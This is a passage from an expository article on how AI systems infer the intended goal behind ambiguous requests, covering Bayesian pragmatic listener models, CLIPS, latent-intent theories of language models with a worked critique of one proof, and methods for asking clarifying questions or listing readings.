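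To test the model, Frank and Goodman asked one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would choose for an object. They told a second group that the speaker had used an unknown word, and asked which object it referred to. These answers measured how much each object stood out on its own, which the model used as its prior. A third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the bets about speakers (r = 0.98) and with the third group's bets (r = 0.99). Easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100 percent, raised the second figure somewhat. Without them, the correlation was still 0.87.

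The model has three parts. Applied to requests, they are:

- **A literal listener, L₀.** This listener rules out the goals that a wording cannot express and otherwise keeps to the prior.
- **A speaker, S.** The speaker prefers wordings that would lead the literal listener to the right goal, but also prefers cheap ones. The probability of choosing wording w for goal g is proportional to exp(λ[ln L₀(g|w) − cost(w)]), where λ is the speaker's rationality. At λ = 0 the speaker picks at random from the wordings that fit the goal, and as λ grows the speaker chooses the best one more and more reliably.
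- **A pragmatic listener, L₁.** This listener works backwards from the speaker's choice with Bayes' rule, so L₁(g|w) is proportional to P(g) × S(w|g).

Let λ be 1, and let the cost be 0 for "clean up my downloads" and ln 4, about 1.39, for each exact wording, such as "sort my downloads into subfolders". The speaker's formula then reduces to L₀(g|w) multiplied by a penalty of 1 for the short wording and 1/4 for an exact one.

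A requester who wants old files deleted (goal A) gives the short wording a weight of 1/4, because the literal listener would guess A a quarter of the time. The exact wording always works, but a penalty for its length lowers its weight to 1/4 too, so the requester uses each wording half the time. A requester who wants sorting (goal B) gives the short wording a weight of 1/2 and the exact one 1/4, so they use the short one two times in three. The weights for removing duplicates (goal C) are the same as for A.

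| Goal | Prior | Chance of saying "clean up my downloads" | Prior × chance | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old files | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/14 ≈ 0.21 |
| B: sort files | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| C: remove duplicates | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/14 ≈ 0.21 |

The probability of sorting rises from 0.50 to 0.57, because the people most willing to rely on the short wording are those whose goal the system would have guessed anyway. The uncertainty after "clean up my downloads" falls only slightly, from 1.5 bits to about 1.41. The system would have sorted the files without this reasoning too, and sorting them will still be wrong three times in seven.

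The requesters save some effort, since only five in twelve requests now use an exact wording, compared with half in the original example. The best system still succeeds three times in four overall. People who want sorting type less and lose nothing by it, as the second view predicts.

The figure of 4/7 depends on assumptions that nobody has measured for real requesters. One is that the literal listener takes the prior into account. In Frank and Goodman's supplementary materials, the literal listener instead treats every object that fits the word as equally likely. With that listener, all three kinds of requester would use the short wording equally often, and the probability of sorting would stay at 0.50. The result also depends on the cost of exact wordings, especially if requesters are perfectly rational. If that cost were slightly below ln 4, such requesters would spell out goals A and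 C every time, so "clean up my downloads" would always mean sorting. If it were slightly above ln 4, they would all use the short wording, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

### Learning preferences from a flight request

A request can also reveal why the requester wants something. A traveler who asks for "the JetBlue flight" mentions the airline but not the price, which suggests that the airline matters more to them. If that flight happens to be expensive, a system that looks only at the choice might conclude that the traveler likes expensive flights. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both the wording and the choice to infer a reward function, here a set of weights on eight features of a flight.

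The model treats the speaker as a mixture of two speakers. One chooses words that will get the listener to book the right flight now, and the other describes lasting preferences that will be useful for later bookings. The listener infers the speaker's preference weights from the words and updates its estimate after every request.

Lin and colleagues collected requests by pairing online workers for a booking game. One player received hidden preferences and described the best of three flights, and the other tried to book it. The players produced 2,568 messages in 813 games. Given a player's messages, the full model picked the player's best flight from new sets of three 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for a version that used only the description of preferences and 52.8 percent for one that used only the choice of flight. Random guessing would be right about 33 percent of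 the time.

Most of the benefit therefore came from treating the words as evidence about preferences, and adding the choice of flight contributed another 1.3 points. The evaluation used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so less articulate requesters might be harder to understand. The model also can't resolve some ambiguities. Someone who writes "I like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may be using "jetblue" only to identify the flight.

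### CLIPS: combining words with actions

CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, applies the same idea to an assistant that can watch the requester. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested it mainly in a grid game where a person wants one of four colored gems. Locked doors block the way, and each needs a key of the same color. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors, but it doesn't know which gem the person wants.

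When the person walks some way and says "Can you pass me the red key?", CLIPS goes through four steps:

1. For each gem, it works out a joint plan by which the person and the assistant could reach it.
2. It picks out the important actions in each plan, such as handing over a certain key, and forms possible commands from them. A language model then scores how likely the person's words are as a phrasing of each command.
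3. It combines these scores with how well each plan fits the person's movements. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each gem.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems, weighted by their probabilities.

In step 3, the assistant has to ignore its own behavior. If it assumed that its standing still was part of the plan, it might conclude that the person wanted a gem that required no help.

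In one test there were three red keys, and CLIPS used the person's path to work out which one they needed. In another, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. In a third, the person asked CLIPS to unlock a red door when there were two, and their goal was still uncertain. CLIPS chose the door that led to both of the likely gems. It could do this because its fourth step can look for an action that works on several readings without first deciding which is right.

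Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran 30 problems in the gem game, and 100 people each judged 15 of them. They also ran 25 problems in a simulated household. In a typical one, a person put three plates on the table and then asked, "Could you get the forks and knives?"

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gem game | Share of chosen help that was right, gem game | Probability given to the true goal, household |
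|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

The gap between 0.55 and 0.74 shows the benefit of context, since the words were the same in both cases. Two assistants that took instructions literally got 58 and 65 percent of their help right. CLIPS's judgments also correlated closely with people's, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result earlier in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They modeled an outside observer watching a person and a robot in the same game, and the model's guesses about the pair's goal had a correlation of 0.96 with human guesses.

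The comparison with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each scene, whereas the human participants watched an animation. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, later adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 scenarios, described them in text, and compared language models with 52 people. Given the same information as people, GPT-4o identified the person's goal in 50 percent of scenarios, compared with 80 percent for people. With seven worked examples and some extra rules, it reached 85 percent, a lead of only one scenario. Still, a general-purpose model had matched people on grids like these without CLIPS's explicit planning.

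### When the requester leaves out too much

All these models assume a requester who leaves out only what the listener can recover. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. The models in the study followed instructions for stacking colored blocks, and some instructions left out the color or the number. The natural inference is that the missing detail is the same as for the previous stack. This was always right for a speaker named Pragmatic Pia, but wrong in 8 out of 12 such cases for another named Literal Lisa, although her explicit instructions were reliable.

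Without being given any examples, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the natural inference with Pia 98, 92 and 89 percent of the time, respectively. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to reason about implied meaning, cites studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that models still struggle with such inferences, but these newer models did well on at least this simple kind.

They were worse at adapting to Lisa. After each attempt they saw the structure she had wanted, yet Claude kept making the same inference 92 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1 dropped to 79 percent and Gemini to 70. All three became less confident, Claude only barely. When the models could give up a few points to ask a clarifying question, none of them asked Lisa many more questions than Pia.

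An assistant that serves a whole office faces a similar problem. One colleague writes "the usual format" and means the current one, while another writes it having forgotten that the format changed last month. Assuming the current format is efficient with the first colleague but a mistake with the second, so the assistant needs to learn whose omissions it can safely fill in.

### The problem of the known list

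A more basic objection is that these models seem to need the possible goals and wordings specified in advance. Frank and Goodman's listeners chose among three objects, and CLIPS chose among four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks. Someone who types "clean up my downloads" could want almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that CLIPS goes through every goal, plan and command, which becomes impossible when there are too many.

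Listing the possible wordings is the easier half of the problem. The RSA speaker model compares what was said with what could have been said, so someone has to supply the alternatives. Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short messages from their data. CLIPS doesn't need such a set, because its language model can score any phrasing of a command. But it leaves out some of Grice's reasoning, because it compares possible commands without modeling why the person chose this phrasing over a clearer one.

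A long list of possible goals is also manageable, up to a point. The preferences in the flight game could take 390,625 values, so Lin and colleagues used sampling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest having a language model propose likely commands for CLIPS. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) cites a related approach to open-ended goals, in which a program generates candidate goals and filters them with Bayes' rule.

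But filtering can't recover a goal the system never considered. Suppose the requester wants the downloads folder moved to an external drive, and the system considers only deleting old files, sorting, and removing duplicates. The requester mentions that every file in the folder matters and that there are no duplicates. The system correctly rules out deleting old files and removing duplicates. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, it becomes certain that the requester wants the files sorted, which is wrong even though each step of the inference is sound.

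Grice anticipated part of this problem when he noted that the list of possible explanations for a remark may be open, and that what the speaker implied is then indeterminate in the same way. A system can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but that doesn't help it decide what to do with the folder. It needs a source of plausible goals that nobody listed in advance, and a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing is the obvious candidate.

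## How a language model can infer the intended task

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text without being given a list of writers' possible goals. But what people write next depends on why they are writing, so a model can't predict it well unless its predictions reflect what the writer was trying to do. In *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Jiang (2023) develops this idea into a theory of how next-word prediction leads a model to infer intent.

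### Prediction without a list of goals

In Jiang's model, a writer first draws an intention (the goal) from a prior and then draws a message (the wording) that expresses it. Many messages can express the same intention, just as programmers can write many programs for the same computation. Ambiguity concerns only the inference from the message to the intention.

A language is unambiguous if every message identifies its intention with certainty. Programming languages are unambiguous, since even a program with a bug specifies one definite computation. A language is ε-ambiguous if the intention behind each message has a probability of at least 1 − ε given the message, so a smaller ε means a clearer message. Jiang classifies natural languages as ε-ambiguous and argues that ε must be small for any meaningful message, which would otherwise be gibberish.

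If people write this way, the probability of a particular reply to a wording is

P(reply | wording) = Σ P(goal | wording) × P(reply | wording, goal)

where the sum runs over every goal that people have. An assistant like CLIPS works from the right-hand side, so someone has to specify the goals. A language model learns the left-hand side directly, from text and what followed it. Since the two sides are equal, a model that learned the left one perfectly would reply as if it had listed every goal and weighted each by its posterior.

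Suppose the training text contains thousands of exchanges in which someone typed "clean up my downloads" and a helper did what that person wanted. In half of the exchanges the helper sorted the files, in a quarter the helper deleted old files, and in a quarter the helper removed duplicates. A model trained on this text will predict those replies at those rates. If a few people wanted to move the folder to an external drive, the model will give that reply a low probability, even though nobody listed it as a possible goal. The model can still miss a goal that never appears in similar exchanges.

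Jiang also bounds the effect of ambiguity. The model's probability for any reply differs by at most ε from what it would be given the true intention. The true goal has a weight of at least 1 − ε in the sum, so the other goals together have at most ε and can't shift the result by more than that. For someone who wants to sort their downloads, ε is 1/2. A model given that intention would sort with probability 1, but the trained model sorts with probability 1/2, so the error equals the bound.

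A model that always sorts matches the requester's goal in half of cases, while one that copies these proportions, picking sorting half the time and each of the other two goals a quarter of the time, matches it in only 3 cases out of 8 (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼). The system therefore still needs a rule for turning its predictions into a choice.

The bound assumes a perfectly trained model. Jiang acknowledges that a small model's predictions can be arbitrarily far from real language use, and that the theory doesn't apply in that case.

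Requiring a small ε for every message causes a more serious problem, because it rules out ambiguity. For someone who wants to delete old files, the posterior probability of their actual goal is 1/4, so ε is 3/4. Whenever two goals share a wording, at least one of them has a posterior of 1/2 or less, because the two can't add up to more than 1. If ε were below 1/2 for every writer and every message, no two goals could share a wording. The theory makes more sense as a claim about most of the people who use a wording. If 98 percent of them mean the same thing, ε is 0.02 for those people and at least 0.98 for everyone else.

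### Whether a second message helps

A second message might reduce the doubt left by the first. Jiang claims that when two messages independently express the same intention, with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂, the pair has an ambiguity of ε₁ε₂. For example, two messages with an ambiguity of 0.2 each would have a combined ambiguity of 0.04.

This is false in general. Suppose people want to sort their files four times as often as they want to remove duplicates, and nobody wants anything else. Someone who wants sorting writes "clean up my downloads" and then "they're a mess". People with either goal are equally likely to write these messages, so the messages carry no information about the goal. Each message alone has ε = 0.2 because sorting had a probability of 0.8 to begin with. After both messages the probability is still 0.8, so ε is still 0.2.

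Jiang's proof assumes that both messages share one intention, but it mistakenly applies the prior as if the writer had drawn a new intention for each message. The figure of 0.04 is the probability that two separate draws would both produce the rarer goal (0.2 × 0.2). The writer draws only once, so the correct probability is 0.2.

With two possible goals, the correct rule is

combined odds = (odds after message 1 alone × odds after message 2 alone) / prior odds

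The division removes the extra copy of the prior. In the example, the odds are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, so they stay at 4 to 1. In each row of this table, either message alone would leave ε = 0.2:

| Prior odds of the true goal | How much each message raises the odds | ε₁ε₂ | Actual ambiguity of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 in favor | not at all | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Even | 4 times | 0.04 | 0.059 |
| 4 to 1 against | 16 times | 0.04 | 0.015 |

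The product is roughly right when the goals start out equally likely, but far too optimistic when the confidence came from the prior rather than the words. Repeating a vague request in other vague words therefore gains the requester nothing. A second message is also rarely independent of the first, because someone who left out a detail that seemed obvious will probably leave it out again.

Jiang tested the theory on artificial languages with six intentions and an alphabet of 18 letters. In the unambiguous language, each intention had three letters of its own. In the ambiguous languages, messages also contained some letters belonging to other intentions. A GPT-style model with about 21 million parameters learned the languages from samples. Its predictions were close to the ideal predictions for the true intention when the language was unambiguous, but the gap grew as ambiguity increased. Adding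 messages with the same intention narrowed the gap. But the six intentions came up equally often in the long run, so the experiment couldn't have revealed the problem with uneven priors.

### Examples in the prompt

Jiang applies the same multiplication to worked examples in a prompt, which raises the same objection. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, point out that under this theory examples would always reduce ambiguity, but in practice they often don't. They say the discrepancy arises because the theory ignores uneven priors.

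A model could reasonably continue the unfinished sentence "Albert Einstein was…" with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", depending on the task. If the requester first writes "Nikola Tesla was inventor; Isaac Newton was mathematician; Marie Curie was chemist", the task is evidently to name a profession. These examples are evidence of what the requester wants to know about Einstein, even though they contain no facts about him.

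Jiao and colleagues define the ambiguity of a prompt as one minus the posterior probability of the most probable task, which is how often a system would be wrong if it always chose that task. For "clean up my downloads" the ambiguity is 0.5. When the system learns that the disk is full and rules out sorting, the entropy falls from 1.5 bits to 1, but the ambiguity stays at 0.5 because two equally likely goals remain.

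Their error bound for a prompt without examples adds this ambiguity to the error left over from training, so it no longer assumes perfect training. However, the training term grows with the size of the vocabulary raised to a power slightly above the maximum text length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, and ignoring constants, the term falls below 1 only if the number of training tokens has more than 1,900 digits. The theorem therefore gives no useful error rate for a real model, but it is useful for showing that more training text reduces the training error without reducing the ambiguity.

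For prompts with examples, Jiao and colleagues show that each example multiplies the ambiguity term by at most c × ε, if the examples barely influence one another. Here c is the ratio between the prior probabilities of the most common task and the rarest. Their ε combines the ambiguity of the query, A₀, with that of the least clear example, A₁:

ε = 1/(1 − A₀) × A₁/(1 − A₁)

The theorem guarantees that examples help if ε is below 1/c, so a more uneven prior requires clearer examples. If c is 4 and each example has an ambiguity of 0.05, then ε is about 0.105, and each example cuts the ambiguity term to 42 percent of its previous value. For a query with an ambiguity of 0.5, three examples bring the term from 0.5 to below 0.04. If each example has an ambiguity of 0.2, c × ε is 2, and the theorem does not guarantee that examples help.

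Examples can still help when they don't meet this threshold. A single very rare task makes c enormous, even if nobody would read the prompt that way. Weak evidence also adds up. If there are only two tasks, twenty independent examples that each favor the right one by 1.2 to 1 multiply its odds by about 38.

A more important restriction is that the most probable task for each example must match the most probable task for the query alone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover examples that overturn the default reading, which are the ones a requester most needs. Someone who wants nationalities might write "Isaac Newton was English; Marie Curie was Polish" because the model would otherwise name Einstein's profession. Bayes' rule handles this case easily. If the prior favors professions by 4 to 1 and each example favors nationalities by 10 to 1, two examples leave odds of 25 to 1 for nationalities.

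### The most probable task may not be the one this requester meant

The bounds from Jiao and colleagues compare the model's reply with the right reply for the most probable task. If 95 percent of the people who type "clean up my downloads" want sorting, the ambiguity is only 0.05, even when the person typing wants to delete old files. As with the error floor in the first view, the errors affect people with unusual goals.

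The most common meaning of a request in the training text may also differ from its most common meaning among a system's users. Most people who write "archive the folder" may want to compress it, but most people at a law firm may want to move it to the records system. Developers usually train models further on human ratings of their replies. Jiang describes this as changing which intentions the model's replies are likely to express, given the intention behind the prompt. This training can make harmful replies rarer, but it doesn't reveal which of the two meanings a particular lawyer intended.

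### Artificial homonyms and hypernyms

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied how very small language models learn ambiguous words. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 50 versions of two collections of text, one of recipes and one of simple children's stories. In 48 of the versions, they replaced between 1 and 50 pairs of words with invented words. Some pairs had unrelated meanings, such as "marmalade" and "structure", which they merged into the homonym "structalade". Others had similar meanings, such as "mango" and "papaya", which they merged into "papango", a hypernym (a general term that covers more specific ones). Only "structalade" is ambiguous in the linguist's strict sense, because "papango" just doesn't specify which fruit.

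When the invented words replaced every occurrence of the originals, the models predicted the next token more accurately overall. The improvement closely followed the reduction in vocabulary relative to the length of the text. Regneri and colleagues connect this with the argument of Piantadosi and colleagues that ambiguity makes language efficient. The result supports that argument only weakly, because merging words also made prediction easier. A model predicting "papango" doesn't have to choose between mango and papaya. When the invented words replaced only half of the occurrences, overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

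The results also differed between the two kinds of word, which the average doesn't show. The models predicted passages with artificial homonyms less accurately than passages without any of the affected words. Passages with artificial hypernyms were no harder to predict, and were easier when the replacement was complete.

Regneri and colleagues then looked for disambiguation inside the models. They compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with versions ending in "marmalade" instead of "one". The clue "marmalade" moved the model's internal representation toward that of a sentence about marmalade, mainly in the middle layers. For the artificial hypernyms, a similar clue had almost no effect. Without a clue, the representation of a homonym was closer to the more frequent of its two original words.

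This fits the idea that context shifts the posterior and that the model otherwise defaults to the more common meaning. But the sentence with the clue and the marmalade sentence both contained "marmalade", which could explain some of the similarity. Regneri and colleagues also note that mango and papaya may be so alike that there was little left to change. If larger models leave hypernyms open in the same way, that would be harmless in a story, where a papango never has to be identified as either fruit, but an agent ordering groceries has to buy one or the other.

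### The limit on what an utterance reveals

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate a ceiling on how often any system can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone. In the notation for requests, they split the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(G|E) = H(G|E,C) + I(G;C|E)

The first part remains even when the listener has the context, and only context can resolve the second. The downloads requests are missing 0.75 bits. If the context is how full the disk is, knowing it resolves 0.5 of those bits and leaves 0.25.

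For K possible meanings, the success rate p of any system that has only the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(G|E) − h(p)] / log₂(K − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For the downloads requests, this gives a ceiling of about 85 percent, compared with a true best of 75. That is loose, but the theorem of Mguni and colleagues gave no limit at all for a case this small. Both results come from Fano's inequality, and Cheng and Cotterell use a more precise form of it.

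Cheng and Cotterell ran one of their tests in Mandarin, in which speakers often drop pronouns. A line that literally reads "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?", but the words don't specify who is supposed to have it. Using subtitles from Chinese television, they trained small networks to predict the intended pronoun from the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise predicts "I", was right 85 percent of the time. None of the models did much better, and all stayed below the calculated ceiling of about 93 percent.

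The rule reached 85 percent mainly because about four-fifths of the lines included the pronoun. When the pronoun was missing, the rule was right only about a quarter of the time. The ceiling is also questionable, because it appears to be based only on 13 forms (the twelve pronouns and no pronoun) and to ignore clues in the rest of the line. A model that used those clues well could in principle exceed it.

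In another test, people had described one of three color chips to a partner, with phrases such as "darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the partner chose the right chip. Networks that had the phrase but not the chips came within a set distance of the right color less than 70 percent of the time, which was the estimated ceiling. The partner's task was easier because the phrase only had to distinguish one chip from two others.

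The title of Cheng and Cotterell's paper is broader than its theorems. Their limit applies to an utterance without context, and they leave the effect of adding context to future work. They count earlier conversation as context, and text corpora contain plenty of it. A model that reads the whole exchange has some of that context, so its limit is higher.

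## Third view: the system should ask, or show the readings it sees

On the third view, when the readings of a request have seriously different consequences, a system should ask the requester which one they meant, or list the readings and let them choose. Even with perfect data on how people use "clean up my downloads", a system that guesses can still sort the files of someone who wanted the duplicates deleted, because only that person knows which goal they have.

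Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that receives a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip but plans a vacation. It books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting venue. One question about the trip's purpose would have prevented this. A defender of the second view could reply that a better listener would have inferred the purpose from the meeting times without asking. That seems fair for the business trip, but it doesn't help with the downloads folder, where even a perfect listener is wrong half the time.

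Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, recommend that AI systems ask clarifying questions because a model trained on average preferences can fail people with unusual goals.

### What a question is worth

Suppose half of the people who say "clean up my downloads" want the files sorted, a quarter want old files deleted, and a quarter want duplicates removed. If the system asks, "Do you want anything removed?", half will say no, which leaves only sorting. The other half will say yes, which leaves two equally likely goals, or 1 bit of uncertainty.

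The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

EIG = H(goal now) − Σ P(answer) × H(goal after that answer)

For this question, the expected information gain is 1.5 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit. The system's chance of doing the right thing rises from 0.50 to 0.75, because it is always right after a "no" and right half the time after a "yes".

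The system could instead ask, "Do you want old files deleted?" Only a quarter of requesters will say yes, so the expected information gain is lower, at about 0.81 bits. But the chance of doing the right thing still rises to 0.75 (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔), so a question that yields more information doesn't always lead to a better result.

Decision theory has a more direct measure, the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to clarifying questions:

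V = (average benefit of the best action after the answer) − (average benefit of the best action now)

An answer that wouldn't change what the system does has no value by this measure, unless it leads to a useful follow-up question. In their example, someone requests an image of a family having breakfast, and the system could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food would usually seem more important, but the wood matters more if the image is for a furniture catalog.

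The value can be compared with the time an interruption takes if both are measured in minutes. Suppose a correctly tidied folder saves the requester 10 minutes, a harmless mistake saves nothing, and answering a question takes 1 minute. Without asking, the system sorts the files and saves 5 minutes on average. Asking "Do you want anything removed?" raises this to 7.5 minutes, or 6.5 after subtracting the minute spent answering. If the system follows every yes with "Old files or duplicates?", it always gets the job right and asks 1.5 questions on average, for a net saving of 8.5 minutes. Each question increases the net saving, so both are worth asking.

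### Irreversible mistakes

Now suppose that 19 out of 20 people who type "clean up my downloads" want their old files deleted, and the other one wants the files sorted. Sorting by mistake is harmless, but deleting by mistake may not be. The value of asking "Should I delete the old files?" depends on how much a wrong deletion would cost:

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Best action without asking | Average benefit without asking | Value of asking |
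|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Delete | 9.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 100 minutes | Delete | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 200 minutes | Sort | 0.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The answer gives about 0.29 bits of information in every row, so a system that considered only information gain would treat the three cases alike. If a question takes a minute to answer, the system should ask whenever a wrong deletion would waste more than 10 minutes.

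In the first row's example, an agent can often skip the question by moving the old files to the trash, where the requester can recover them.

These calculations depend on the system's probabilities being right. If a system wrongly estimated that 999 out of 1,000 requesters wanted deletion, it would calculate the value of asking in the last row as only about 0.2 minutes and delete the files without asking. This is a danger with models that settle on one reading without any sign of doubt.

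### Testing questions on possible solutions

To calculate the information gain, the system needs a set of possible goals. Kobalczyk and colleagues have a language model generate possible solutions instead. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet its stated requirements but would be unacceptable to the requester. One of their examples is a programming exercise for a function, `remove_duplicates`, that should remove from a list of numbers all elements that occur more than once. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5] or [3].

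Their method, active task disambiguation, has six steps:

1. The model generates a varied set of solutions that meet the requirements so far.
2. It generates several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
4. It uses these answers to estimate each question's information gain, and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the question with the highest score.
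6. It adds the answer to the requirements and, if necessary, starts again.

The method treats all the generated solutions as equally likely, so the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits them most evenly. It ignores how common each goal is, even when the system knows this. In the downloads example, the method would rate "Do you want anything removed?" and "Do you want old files deleted?" as equally informative, because each separates one goal from the other two.

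But ignoring the model's own probabilities helped in a guessing game. The model could ask ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, and Kobalczyk and colleagues then scored how highly it ranked the right one, from 0 to 10. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, questions chosen as if the possible animals were equally likely averaged 6.2. Using the model's own probabilities gave 4.1, and simply asking the model for a good question gave 4.9. The 15 animals included a pangolin, a platypus and an emperor scorpion, so a preference for common animals may have lowered the score. People's requests are probably more predictable than this set of animals.

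They also tested the method on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. Here a "question" was a proposed test case, such as a claim that the function returns 3 for a certain list, and the simulated requester confirmed or rejected it. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed the hidden tests:

| Model and problems | Before any questions | After four ordinary questions | After four questions chosen by information gain |
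|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | about 44 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | about 70 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | about 32 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | about 36 | 62.9 | 75.3 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues say that the advantage of choosing questions this way is smaller for more capable models. That is true on HumanEval, but on APPS the more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, gained more. Both models are old, so these figures don't show how much current models would gain.

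Only part of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that test cases also filter out programs with bugs, so they help even when the instructions are clear. The simulated requester was also unusually reliable, because its answers came from running a correct program. The method doesn't decide whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking.

However, asking can reveal a goal that the system never considered, which the inference methods of the second view can't do. A person asked "Do you want anything removed?" can answer, "No, just move it to my external drive."

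### Training a system to ask

M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, using image generation as the task. They had a language model break very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, such as the color of a car. They then hid 1 to 15 of these details and turned the rest into a natural-sounding request.

The assistant, based on the small open model Qwen3-8B, received only the request. It questioned a simulated user, another language model that had the full description but was supposed to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote a final description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details in this description. For each request, the training compared 32 attempts and reinforced those that recovered more details than average. This needed no recorded conversations with people, because the full description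 already contained the details missing from the request.

On 78 new requests, the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details, and the trained one 78.2 percent. When neither could ask anything, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained one 13.6 percent, so the training had made the model better at asking questions but not at guessing.

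It was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking questions. When the trained assistants could decide how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most important questions first. With impatient users, this version did slightly worse than the one trained with patient users (65.9 percent compared with 69.1 percent).

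They then ran a study with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. The questions raised the description's similarity to the ideal description by 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The images also improved more with the trained assistant. These differences are statistically clear, but it is hard to know whether participants would have noticed them.

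The participants left out useful details even though they could look at the photograph the whole time and their first requests were typically 74 words long. This supports the third view because it suggests people can't reliably tell in advance which details a system will need.

### Showing the readings

The system could also answer every reading at once instead of asking. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model called IntentRL to do this. In one of their examples, the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. IntentRL states each reading and gives a database query for it, so the requester can pick the right one without another exchange.

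The training data contained the correct answers to each question but didn't need any descriptions of the readings. The reward depended on whether the question was ambiguous:

- **Ambiguous questions.** The reward was recall, the share of the correct answers that the model found. If there were two correct answers and the model gave only one, it scored 1/2.
- **Clear questions.** The reward was precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct. If the model gave the right answer along with two unnecessary ones, it scored 1/3.

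The precision reward discourages the model from finding ambiguity everywhere. On ambiguous questions, however, extra wrong answers cost it nothing.

IntentRL started from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It found every correct answer for 74 percent of ambiguous database questions. A Qwen model almost 60 times larger did so for 18 percent when Saparina and Lapata simply instructed it to list the readings. On a different set of database questions, which IntentRL hadn't trained on, the figures were 49 percent for IntentRL and 38 percent for the larger model. The stated readings were also useful as explanations. Human judges checked a sample of ambiguous questions and found that about nine in ten readings fit the answers that came with them.

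The results were more mixed for questions about a passage of text. IntentRL found all the answers to 61 percent of the ambiguous questions. But on clear questions, only 41 percent of its answers were correct on average, the same as before training, because it often added unnecessary readings. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, too many readings are better than one wrong reading. That seems right for a single dangerous request, but someone who asks fifty clear questions a day would soon stop reading the lists of answers.

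They also compared IntentRL with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. IntentRL's answers were more similar to the correct ones (83.0 percent compared with 75.1). They take this as a sign that listing the readings can work better than asking, but the two methods used different underlying models, and the score doesn't measure the effort of choosing from the list.

Whether to list the readings or ask a question also depends on how many readings there are. A user can quickly compare two or three. With 1,024 equally likely readings, ten good yes-or-no questions will identify the right one, which is tedious but much better than reading the whole list. IntentRL gives at most five readings, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may suit cases with more.

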